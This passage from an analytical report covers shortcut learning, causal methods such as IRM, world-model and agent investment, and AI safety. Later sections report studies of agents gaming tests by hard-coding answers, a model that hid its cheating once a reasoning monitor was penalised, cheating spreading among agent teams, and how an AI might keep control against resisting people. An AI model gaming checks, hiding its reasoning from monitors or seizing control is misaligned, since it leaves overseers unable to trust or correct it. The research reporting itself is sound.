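| After balancing the background | 93% | 93% | 10% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All three cues, reweighted at each place | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.1% |

Balancing the background fixed the problem the developer knew about, but made the program nearly useless wherever the watermark's correlation with the label reverses. A test with new backgrounds would show only the improvement.

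Real networks also replace one shortcut with another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2023) used pictures of cars with two spurious cues, the background and a nearby object. Methods that received labels for only one cue tended to reduce the network's reliance on that cue but increase its reliance on the other. Group DRO and last-layer retraining are vulnerable to this problem because they protect only the groups that someone has defined.

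### Tuning at each site

The last row of the table shows why a developer might keep unstable cues. A reversed background still carries information, so a program that learns its new meaning can do better than one that uses shape alone. Hospitals use this approach when they tune Epic's version 2 on their own records.

Tuning can take very little data when the shift is large. If a developer knows that the background predicts the correct label either 95% or 10% of the time at a new site, ten labelled photographs are enough to tell which, with less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of error. Smaller differences require more labelled examples, and rare outcomes such as sepsis require even more.

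In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) worked out how far causal knowledge can reduce the need for local data. In one example, a model predicts skin cancer in a new population. The causes of the disease probably predict it as before, and a symptom might too. The developer can train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes and the symptom, both with plentiful old data, then use a few labelled patients from the new population to choose between them.

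For linear regression, they proved that the number of new patients needed is roughly proportional to (log M)/Δ, where M is the number of candidate models and Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate and its rivals. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 triples the number of patients needed, and halving the gap doubles it. No method can reliably do better, even with unlimited old data. Causal knowledge is most useful when conditions have changed a lot, since large shifts tend to produce large gaps. When the gap is small, choosing the wrong candidate does little harm.

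Their procedure also compares the candidates with a model trained only on the new data, and uses that model if none of the candidates performs nearly as well. A developer can therefore try uncertain causal knowledge without much risk.

A model can sometimes adjust without new labels. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Eastwood and co-authors that uses stable cues to learn what the unstable ones indicate in a new setting. The method requires the two kinds of cue to be independent given the label. Ordinary training remained competitive with it on a real medical dataset that was not built to test such methods.

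### Refusing unfamiliar inputs and human review

A product can also pass difficult cases to people. Suppose a customer has 100,000 photographs, a tenth of them from the place with reversed backgrounds, and a filter sends people 80% of those and 5% of the rest, or 12,500 photographs in total. If people sorted these without mistakes, the background rule would make about 6,100 errors on the remainder, compared with 13,500 errors without the filter. The shape rule would make 10,000 errors on the full set, so in this example a fragile model with a good filter makes fewer errors than a robust model without one.

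Photographs from a new place often look familiar, but the example depends on them looking unfamiliar. The training data already contain some cows on sand, and a patient record looks ordinary even if doctors have started ordering blood cultures more freely. A filter that checks whether an input resembles the training data can therefore miss a change in what a familiar cue means. Filters also reject some good inputs, as did the models that Ahmed and colleagues trained to reject mismatched images.

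Developers can also send people the cases on which the model is least certain. This fails when a shortcut makes the model confident in its wrong answers, as in the experiments with surnames and birth cities.

Reviewing a random sample avoids that problem but is slow to reveal errors in small groups. A sample of 1,000 cases will include only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of all cases, so reviewers could easily miss a failure in that group unless they check it separately.

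### Invariant risk minimisation

Developers would rather have a method that finds the stable cues automatically. The best-known attempt with a causal motivation is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and co-authors proposed in 2019. It assumes that the causes of an outcome predict it in the same way everywhere, while the predictive value of other cues varies. The developer must supply training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and label each example with its environment.

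IRM looks for a representation Φ, a way of turning inputs into features, for which a single classifier w is the best possible in every training environment:

minimise the average of R_e(w, Φ) over environments e, subject to w minimising R_e(·, Φ) for every e

R_e is the expected error in environment e. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows when a small change to w would reduce the error in some environment.

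Suppose the cow-and-camel program is trained on data from two sites. The background predicts the animal correctly 95% of the time at one site and 85% at the other, while shape does so 90% of the time at both. The best weight for the background is 2.94 at the first site and 1.73 at the second, so no single weight is best at both. The best weight for shape is 2.20 at both sites, so a representation that keeps shape and drops the background satisfies the constraint.

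IRM needs many training environments when there are many unstable features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others, the unstable ones, vary by environment. If everything is linear, IRM finds the intended solution only when there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. A developer with data from ten hospitals could therefore handle at most nine such dimensions, and medical images probably have far more. With too few environments, a classifier that uses only the unstable features can have a lower training error than the intended one.

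The result for nonlinear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some classifiers come very close to satisfying IRM's practical objective and behave as intended in the training environments, yet act like an ordinarily trained model once conditions differ enough from those environments. If the unstable cues reverse, these classifiers' accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such classifiers, but it removes the guarantee that made the method attractive. More data from the same environments would not help, because the analysis already assumes an unlimited amount.

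### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested IRM and other specialised methods against ordinary training in DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. Each dataset contains images from several sources, such as photographs and cartoons or different camera-trap locations. They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding out one source for the final test. All methods used the same network designs and received the same amount of tuning.

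The table gives average accuracy on the held-out sources. The rows differ in how the researchers chose each method's settings, such as the strength of a penalty.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training sources | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Each training source in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
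| Examples from the test source | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

In DomainBed, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. This is consistent with group DRO's success with birds, because the groups there were combinations of bird and background that isolated the shortcut, while DomainBed's groups were whole data sources.

The averages hide a large difference on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with a deliberate shortcut. The digits' colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source, 80% in another and 10% in a third. When the researchers used examples from the test source to choose settings, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. IRM could evidently reduce reliance on colour, but a developer would need data from the new place to find the right settings,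 and could also use that data for tuning.

Some causally motivated methods may do better. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that its method scored 59.9% on the source with reversed colours, while ordinary training, IRM and group DRO all scored between 21% and 22%. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score only 75%. This is a real gain on an unseen reversal, but researchers deliberately built that reversal into the dataset.

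*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) offers a non-causal explanation for the results, suggesting that a method's success depends mostly on how it trades training error against model complexity. It recommends ordinary training with a complexity penalty, tuned by holding out one training source at a time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that tuning this way gave worse results, but most of the drop for ordinary training came from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the drop was less than a point.

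### Do causal features transfer better?

DomainBed compares training methods for images, where nobody can list the causal features. Tables of data about people allow a more direct test. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features in 16 prediction tasks, in areas such as health, employment and education, by their causal relationship to the outcome. For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as a consequence. They classed obesity as only "arguably causal", since treatment for diabetes can also change a person's weight.

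They then trained models on each set of features and tested them on a different population. In all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature were at least as accurate on the new population as models trained on only the causal ones, allowing for statistical error. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy on the new population in all five tasks where the researchers could test this. IRM and four related methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

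Part of the reason is that the strictly causal models used so few features. For two intensive care tasks, the researchers kept 5 of 7,491. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer. The broader set of arguably causal features is a fairer test, and models using it came closer to those using the full set. In 15 tasks, the two had indistinguishable drops in accuracy between populations.

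Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues report a similar pattern in the 2026 slides for *When Shifts Happen*. On new populations, boosted decision trees scored 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. A standard neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%). IRM scored at most 64.9%.

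Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of extra features to hidden confounders. States have different rules for food stamps, for example, and a dataset may not record all such differences. A feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still carry information about them. In their simulation, the outcome rose with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that the outcome fell as the feature rose. Adding summary statistics for each environment corrected the direction. Discarding a feature because it is not a cause may therefore remove information a model needs to adjust to a new place.

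### Do these benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

Defenders of causal methods can reply that the tests were too mild. In theory, causal features give the best worst-case performance when other features may change without limit, but they don't necessarily win under every moderate change. Nastl and Hardt accept this, and in their own simulations causal features came out ahead only after a strong shift. They also say causal methods may be useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and for predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise doubt that some of their datasets are realistic, since a developer who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label some.

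The reply is a sound defence of the theory but less useful for the commercial argument. Customers pay for performance under the shifts they actually meet, and the tabular tasks use real differences between populations. Nastl and Hardt argue that advocates of causal methods have the burden of finding real datasets where those methods perform better. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why this has been hard. Developers usually can't tell from the available data which features are stable, and a model restricted to stable features may predict poorly where a customer wants to use it.

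Medicine is a plausible place to look for such datasets, because hospitals keep records differently but their patients' bodies work in much the same way. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) proposes training medical models to rely on "physiological invariance", meaning relationships between measurements that biology keeps stable. For instance, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and lactate should change together as a patient's circulation begins to fail. How often a ward orders blood tests may predict the same event, but it depends on local habits.

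The proposal is still a hypothesis. Vallée says there is little direct evidence that such training beats simpler methods, such as adjusting a model's outputs to the local rate of disease. The most promising data are continuous signals like blood pressure waveforms, where the underlying physics is well understood. Vallée accepts that separate models for each site may be better where treatments or definitions of disease differ. A sepsis model faces both problems, so it is a harder case than blood pressure.

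### Where the cheap remedies stop

Developers can usually fix a known shortcut cheaply. If they can identify the cue and collect a few hundred examples where it doesn't predict the label, they can rebalance the data or retrain the last layer. If they can't identify the cue but have labelled data from each customer, they can tune the model separately for each one. These methods address much of what went wrong in the earlier examples, including the bird backgrounds and the hospital markers on X-rays.

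Neither remedy helps when a shift is unforeseen and does harm before anyone can collect labels, as may happen in a hospital during the first weeks of a new epidemic. Causal knowledge could help there, but only if it covers whatever has changed, and IRM's record suggests that developers can't rely on extracting it automatically from a few environments. Human review or a cautious refusal may be the best protection available.

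Even a perfectly robust risk prediction, however, is not enough to decide whom to treat. Suppose a drug would reduce one patient's risk of dying from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 10%. A risk model would correctly rank the first patient higher, but a hospital with one dose would do more good by giving it to the second.

Past records can mislead a hospital about which patients to send home. In 2015, Caruana and co-authors described a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because doctors sent those patients straight to intensive care. Tuning the model on local data would have confirmed the pattern. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that kept them alive.

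The same problem affects monitoring. If a sepsis alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. To measure the benefit, a hospital has to compare patients whose doctors saw the alerts with similar patients whose doctors did not, ideally assigned at random. With a randomised trial, the hospital can answer one causal question without a general causal model. Buying such a model makes more sense for a customer with too many possible actions to test one at a time.

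## Are developers moving toward causal and acting systems, and why?

Developers are moving quickly toward systems that act and more slowly toward systems with explicit causal models. Most of the evidence suggests that buyers mainly want to get work done rather than fix shortcut learning, although driving is a partial exception. Investment figures are easy to misread because companies use terms like "causal AI" and "world model" for three different kinds of product.

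### Causal tools that advise people

Causal-inference software estimates the effect of an action from data and leaves the decision to a person. DoWhy and EconML, two free libraries that Microsoft researchers started, are typical. A DoWhy user draws a diagram of what causes what. The software checks whether the data can be used to estimate the effect under that diagram, estimates it, and then runs checks that could discredit the estimate, such as replacing the real treatment with random noise to see whether the effect disappears. EconML estimates how an effect varies from person to person, which a hospital would need to know to decide which of two patients should get its only dose of a drug. The estimates are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold, and the data can't confirm all of those assumptions.

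The libraries are free, so funding figures don't reflect how much people use them. The companies that sell such software are fairly small. Alembic, which sells causal analysis to large companies, announced in November 2025 that it had raised $145 million at a valuation 15.7 times its previous one. VentureBeat reported that it planned to spend much of the money on a supercomputer. The London firm causaLens puts its total funding at just over $50 million.

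### Learned simulators

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how an environment will change. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as

p(s′, o′, r | s, a),

the probability of the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the current state s and the agent's action a. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start AMI Labs, likewise describes a world model as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, has a definition that doesn't mention actions. In her account, which O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes, world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time".

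Even a model that takes actions as input may not be causal. Suppose a developer trains a driving simulator on recordings of human drivers, who often brake because they have seen a pedestrian the camera missed. In the recordings, pedestrians appear more often after braking. A simulator that learned this association might put a pedestrian in the road whenever the simulated car braked. As in the barometer problem, P(pedestrian | brake) differs from P(pedestrian | do(brake)). The two are equal if the state s includes everything that influenced the driver's choice, or if the drivers braked at random.

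Investors have put far more into world models than into causal-inference firms. AMI Labs has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). World Labs (2026) raised $1 billion in February, and SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026) reports that it had previously raised roughly $230 million. Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million round for a third company, Odyssey, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026).

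The developers give different reasons for building these models, and only AMI Labs's reason resembles the argument from shortcut failures. AMI Labs says it will develop applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", such as industrial process control and healthcare. World Labs puts storytelling and creativity first, followed by robotics and science. Autodesk, a design software company that invested $200 million in World Labs, also emphasised what people could imagine and build, according to Frontier Enterprise's *World Labs musters $1 billion in fresh funds*.

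These sums reflect investors' expectations, since few customers depend on the products yet. World Labs sells a tool for making three-dimensional scenes and announced a new model, Atlas, in November 2026. AMI Labs was still in a "research and building phase" in September, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Fortune (2026) notes that the near-term uses of world models are less obvious than those of AI coding tools. Tech Times reports that recent research from LeCun's circle found current models still brittle.

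### Agents that act

Agents take actions as well as predicting their effects. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is rewarded for good results. Robotaxis and coding agents are the best-known examples. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, announced a $16 billion funding round in February, about 110 times as much as Alembic raised. Robotaxis need cars and depots, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in investors' interest. Software agents also attract large sums. Basis, which makes agents for accountants, raised $100 million in the same month, according to Fortune (2026).

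### What each explanation predicts

One explanation for these investments is that shortcut failures are pushing developers toward causal and acting systems. If so, causal products would grow fastest where distribution shifts are costly, and buyers would say they want reliability. The other explanation is that customers want to automate work. In that case, agents would sell even while unreliable, and buyers would talk about saving time and labour. Both could be partly true, and a company may choose its simulator for one reason and build an agent for another.

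### Driving

Driving fits the first explanation best. A self-driving car that mishandles an unfamiliar situation can kill someone, and a robotaxi operator bears much of the cost of such failures, as Cruise did.

Waymo (2026) gives robustness as the main reason for its simulator, the Waymo World Model. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, so that engineers could create situations Waymo's cars had never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo says this helps it expand safely to new places. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a different action, for instance to check whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. Older methods, which reconstruct a scene from camera footage, fail when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one.

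The replay is a counterfactual simulation, so it is useful only if its pedestrians and drivers react as real ones would have. The Decoder points out that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement.

The need for robustness explains the simulator better than it explains why Waymo built a car that acts. A taxi service sells rides, so its product had to act from the start. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later. The investors quoted in Waymo's funding announcement mention both the growth in rides and the lower rate of serious crashes. Demand for automated driving seems to have led to the product, while the cost of failure shaped how Waymo builds and tests it.

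### Medicine

Distribution shifts are costly in medicine too, and the failure of Epic's first sepsis model was one of the most public of any AI product. Yet version 2 is still correlational. Epic chose to tune the model locally, which is cheaper than building a causal one.

Hospitals' slow adoption of causal products may have other causes, such as regulation or a shortage of staff who can check the assumptions. But the medical customers quoted in causaLens' *Digital Knowledge Workers* don't say they were looking for robustness either. A scientist at Johnson & Johnson says that causaLens' agents do in a day an analysis that used to take a month. A manager at Syneos Health, which runs clinical trials, values "causal-driven answers" mainly because they arrive in minutes instead of weeks.

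### Marketing measurement

Alembic sells mostly to companies that want to know whether their marketing works. Its customers include airlines, consumer goods companies and financial firms, which use the software to connect marketing spending to revenue, according to Pulse 2.0's *Alembic Technologies*.

These customers need a causal estimate even if conditions never change. Suppose a shop advertises shoes to people who recently looked at shoes on its website. Of the people who see the advertisement, 6% buy a pair, compared with 2% of everyone else. If 5.5% of the first group would have bought a pair anyway, the advertisement raised that group's purchase rate by half a percentage point, far less than the four-point difference between the groups. A model could predict every purchase correctly, this year and next, without estimating what would happen if the shop stopped advertising.

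Marketing therefore suggests a third explanation for causal products: some buyers ask causal questions. It also counts against the first explanation. If harm from shifts were driving sales, the specialist causal firms should have found their first customers in medicine or driving, where a missed case of sepsis or a car crash does more harm than a wasted advertising budget. Shops also have a cheap alternative to these firms' products, because they can withhold advertisements from a random group of people and compare sales.

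Some sellers use reliability as a selling point. In a sales presentation for its causal software, Fujitsu (2026) warns that language models and agents give convincing answers without identifying which controllable factor causes the outcome. The presentation is evidence of what the company thinks will persuade managers, but not of what they buy.

### Coding agents

Many programmers adopted AI tools despite distrusting them, as the second explanation predicts. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of developers were using AI tools or planning to, but more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). About 70% of those who used agents said the agents had saved them time on particular tasks. The models have improved a great deal since then, but those improvements can't explain the earlier sales.

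Programmers may tolerate unreliable AI more than other customers do, because they can run the code it writes and discard it if it fails. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The main obstacles they named were cost, data privacy and security. The survey covered AI of every kind, so it can't show why companies give up on agents. Unreliable results could also add to the cost companies cited, if employees have to check everything. But companies that abandon AI projects aren't necessarily buying causal systems instead.

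The history of causaLens is a small test of the two explanations. The company began as a causal AI research lab, so it had good reason to sell causal models if customers wanted them. In October 2025, it launched a platform for building "Digital Workers", agents that carry out whole business processes, and promised customers more output without more staff (causaLens, 2025). Its website now lists causal reasoning as one of four reliability features. Of the six customers quoted there, five mention speed or saving labour, one mentions causation, and none mentions an earlier model that failed. The company chose these quotations, but it would presumably have chosen ones about reliability if it thought they would sell more.

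Reliability may matter more when customers choose between rival agents. In its manifesto, causaLens says that anyone can set up an agent and that its own advantage is reliability, including an understanding of cause and effect. On this account, customers turn to agents because they need labour, and causal reasoning helps a seller compete with other sellers.

### Causal knowledge that nobody set out to build

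Developers can also end up with causal systems without choosing to build them. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a model can learn from observational data, but much of the text that trains language models describes interventions and their results. Examples include reports of clinical trials, programmers' accounts of how they found bugs, and descriptions of recipes that failed because someone left out the yeast.

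Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a model can learn how to experiment by imitating an expert's experiments. They built simulated systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The researchers trained a network to copy the expert's actions, and the network took no actions of its own during this training.

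In every training example, the variable D had no effect on the variable E. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran experiments, discovered the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched rules based on correlations. The network had passively learned a method for finding causes, but it could apply that method only by intervening in the new system, not by just watching the variables.

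In a second experiment, explanations resolved an ambiguity that could otherwise lead networks to learn a shortcut. The rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the examples didn't show which of the three mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when the features conflicted, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. An explanation such as "this is a cow because of its horns" could in principle teach a network to rely on the horns rather than the grass in a photograph of a cow.

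The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, it could carry out similar experiments in words, even when the correct answer involved a feature that had never been correct in the examples. It could do this only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and expect training through action to produce more robust strategies.

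*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) relies on the same idea. It uses a language model to propose experiments, on the grounds that scientific writing follows real causal structure because its writers understand it. The language model should help most with familiar subjects and not at all when the variables have meaningless names.

### Can current models design experiments?

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models under those conditions. They gave the variables random names and hid the equations connecting them to an outcome. Each model had a limited budget for observing samples or running experiments. It then had to identify which variables directly affected the outcome and estimate how strongly.

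The hard part is telling direct causes from indirect ones. If A changes B and B changes the outcome, setting A will move the outcome even though A has no direct effect. A model can test for a direct effect by holding B fixed while it changes A. In the simpler, linear version of the task, the models never ran such a controlled experiment at budgets below the highest level, and at the highest level they ran at least one in only 15% of attempts. Making the budget 125 times as large raised the rate of correct answers from 17% to 78%, mostly because the models could try more variables.

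The models did better when someone else had designed the experiments. One mid-range model identified the right structure in 14 of 15 cases when given data from well-controlled experiments, compared with 9 of 15 when given the same amount of poorly controlled data.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the errors they could classify in the linear task to experimental design. That share probably makes the models look better at analysis than they are, because the scoring assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong, and a model that never tested a variable had no chance to misread the result. The same study found that in 80% of linear cases with stored observations, the models had collected enough data to identify the direct causes but never did the necessary calculation. Simple statistical tools helped several families of models considerably, so developers may be able to fix part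 of this cheaply.

Language models have picked up a good deal of causal knowledge as a by-product of training on text, but they don't reliably test one thing at a time. A customer who asks an agent why sales fell may get a plausible answer without the agent running the experiment needed to support it.

### Does acting cure shortcuts?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Tool Use* that an agent that acts during training can learn new spurious correlations, even though seeing the results of its own interventions might be expected to help it unlearn existing ones.

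The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and earned a reward for each correct final answer. In each training run, the researchers attached one irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like an entry in a web index. Searching helped with factual questions, so the cue always appeared where searching was useful. After training, they attached the cue to maths problems, where searching doesn't help.

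The table shows how often the trained agents searched when given two sets of maths problems, with and without the cue. DeepMath is the harder set.

| Cue in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

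Agents trained without any cue searched on less than 4% of the same problems, so the training data had created the association. This evidence is as direct as the evidence from swapped backgrounds, because only the cue changed.

On GSM8K, the web index label raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. A customer who checked only the answers could easily miss the needless searches, which would cost money and take time, and could send private data to an outside service.

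Acting did not help because the agent could choose its tools but not its questions. In training, the cue never appeared on a maths problem, so no action the agent took could reveal that the cue was irrelevant. The reward did not discourage needless searches either. If an agent searches with probability π, its chance of a reward is

π × P(correct | search) + (1 − π) × P(correct | no search).

When the two probabilities of a correct answer are equal, this doesn't depend on π, so training creates no pressure to lower π. An agent learns the effects only of actions it has tried in situations it has encountered, and only as far as the reward reflects those effects.

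The association did not form for every tool. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues to the maths problems, the trained agents showed no clear increase in needless Python use on factual questions. Training had raised the agents' scores on factual validation questions from about 45% to 75%, but had hardly improved their maths. The researchers conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since code-like cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

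If competence makes agents more open to such shortcuts, better agents could have more of them. But the evidence for that link comes from one small model and two tools, and the tools differ in more than how well the agent learned them. The researchers also trained each version only once, so the random seed may explain some of the differences between cues.

Counterexamples removed the shortcut here, as they often do in image classifiers. The researchers varied the share of factual questions among the training questions with the answer-format cue. On DeepMath, the cue raised searches by 21.7 points when all of these questions were factual, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. The second remedy was a penalty. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half the value of a correct answer for each unnecessary call. Needless searches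 fell to 0.3% or less, with no general loss of accuracy. Neither remedy involves a causal model, although the penalty works only if the developer has anticipated the fault and the judging model detects it.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. It resembles shortcut learning, except that the flaw is in the training signal or the test rather than in the mix of examples. An early case is a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. A coding agent can also hack its reward by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which passes the test but fails on other inputs.

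Causal knowledge does not protect against this. An agent that expects a test to pass if it hard-codes the answer is right about the effect of its intervention. An agent that better understands how the grader works can find more ways to exploit it. Robustness theorems don't help either, because they define regret relative to whatever payoff the agent receives, and here that payoff is wrong.

Penalising reward hacking can also lead a model to hide it. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, a monitor detected reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention to cheat.

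### How cheating spreads among agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams whose members read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how this affects reward hacking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had nearly always cheated.

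Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives its rate of cheating in several of them.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

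In the first round, 33% of agents in teams with an empty shared record cheated, even though they had no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and did not see the sentence.

A teammate's cheat could influence an agent by seeming to grant permission or by showing how to pass the test. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, because they changed only the status of the code. The second must also contribute, since many agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. Vaid also looked for a sign of permission in the internal activity of a small open model. The signal was stronger when the cheat was marked as accepted, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so this evidence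 is weak.

In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Imitation may not explain the whole gap, because agents near a cheater may also have seen more failures. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%. Cheating did not always carry over to new work. When agents in the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules, but in a smaller experiment 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again within the same conversation.

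Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. The rates also come from problems with no honest way to pass, most with a cheat the researcher had planted, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

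Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which is a form of external validation for agents. Customers would have to pay for those tests or trust the seller's, as hospitals do with prediction models. Until work is checked this way, an agent that games the visible tests will look more productive than one that reports a broken test and stops, and a buyer who pays for completed tasks may well prefer the agent that games them.

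## What is the safety case for holding back, and can it withstand the market?

Causal knowledge that makes a system more robust could also help it pursue a harmful goal. One response would be to keep AI correlational even where customers would pay for more. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A system can take control from people on purpose only if it can predict the effects of its actions.
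2. A purely correlational system cannot predict those effects.
3. Developers can keep their systems purely correlational.
4. The added safety is worth more than the benefits people would give up.

No prominent author appears to have defended exactly this restriction. The best-known proposals for restraint limit a system's actions or goals rather than its causal knowledge, and the weaknesses of the four premises help explain why.

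### Does taking control require causal knowledge?

A system can carry out a harmful plan by copying one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model trained only to imitate text has no goals of its own, but a user can put a goal in its prompt. The model then writes what a person with that goal would probably write. If that person would know how to break into a computer, the model's output may work even if the model doesn't represent why it works.

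A copied plan is fragile, though, because people who noticed an attack would change passwords and disconnect servers. Each of these countermeasures is an intervention in the system's environment, so a system that kept control despite many of them would be robust to a wide range of interventions. The theorem on robust agents suggests that such a system would need to know a good deal about cause and effect. The premise is therefore plausible for lasting control over people who resist, but not for a single act of damage.

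### Can developers keep a system ignorant of causes?

A correlational system may still guess some effects correctly. If it treated every association as an effect, it would be right about the light switch and wrong about the barometer. Its developers could not easily tell in advance which of its plans would work.

To keep a large language model correlational, a developer would have to remove clinical trials, repair manuals and most of science from its training text, and users could still supply the missing knowledge in their prompts. But the developer of a sepsis score trained on one hospital's records can leave out causal knowledge simply by not adding any.

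### Who gains from restraint?

The restriction would sacrifice a lot of value, since a system without causal knowledge could not advise a hospital on whom to treat. If restraint lowers the probability of a catastrophe by d, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, then restraint is worthwhile when d × L is greater than V, the value given up, but nobody has a reliable estimate of d.

Even if everyone agreed on d, a developer and society could reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's output, and one developer could reduce its probability by 0.1 percentage points by forgoing $10 billion in profit. That reduction is worth $100 billion to society on average. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so the same reduction is worth at most $1 billion to them, and they would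 be at least $9 billion worse off.

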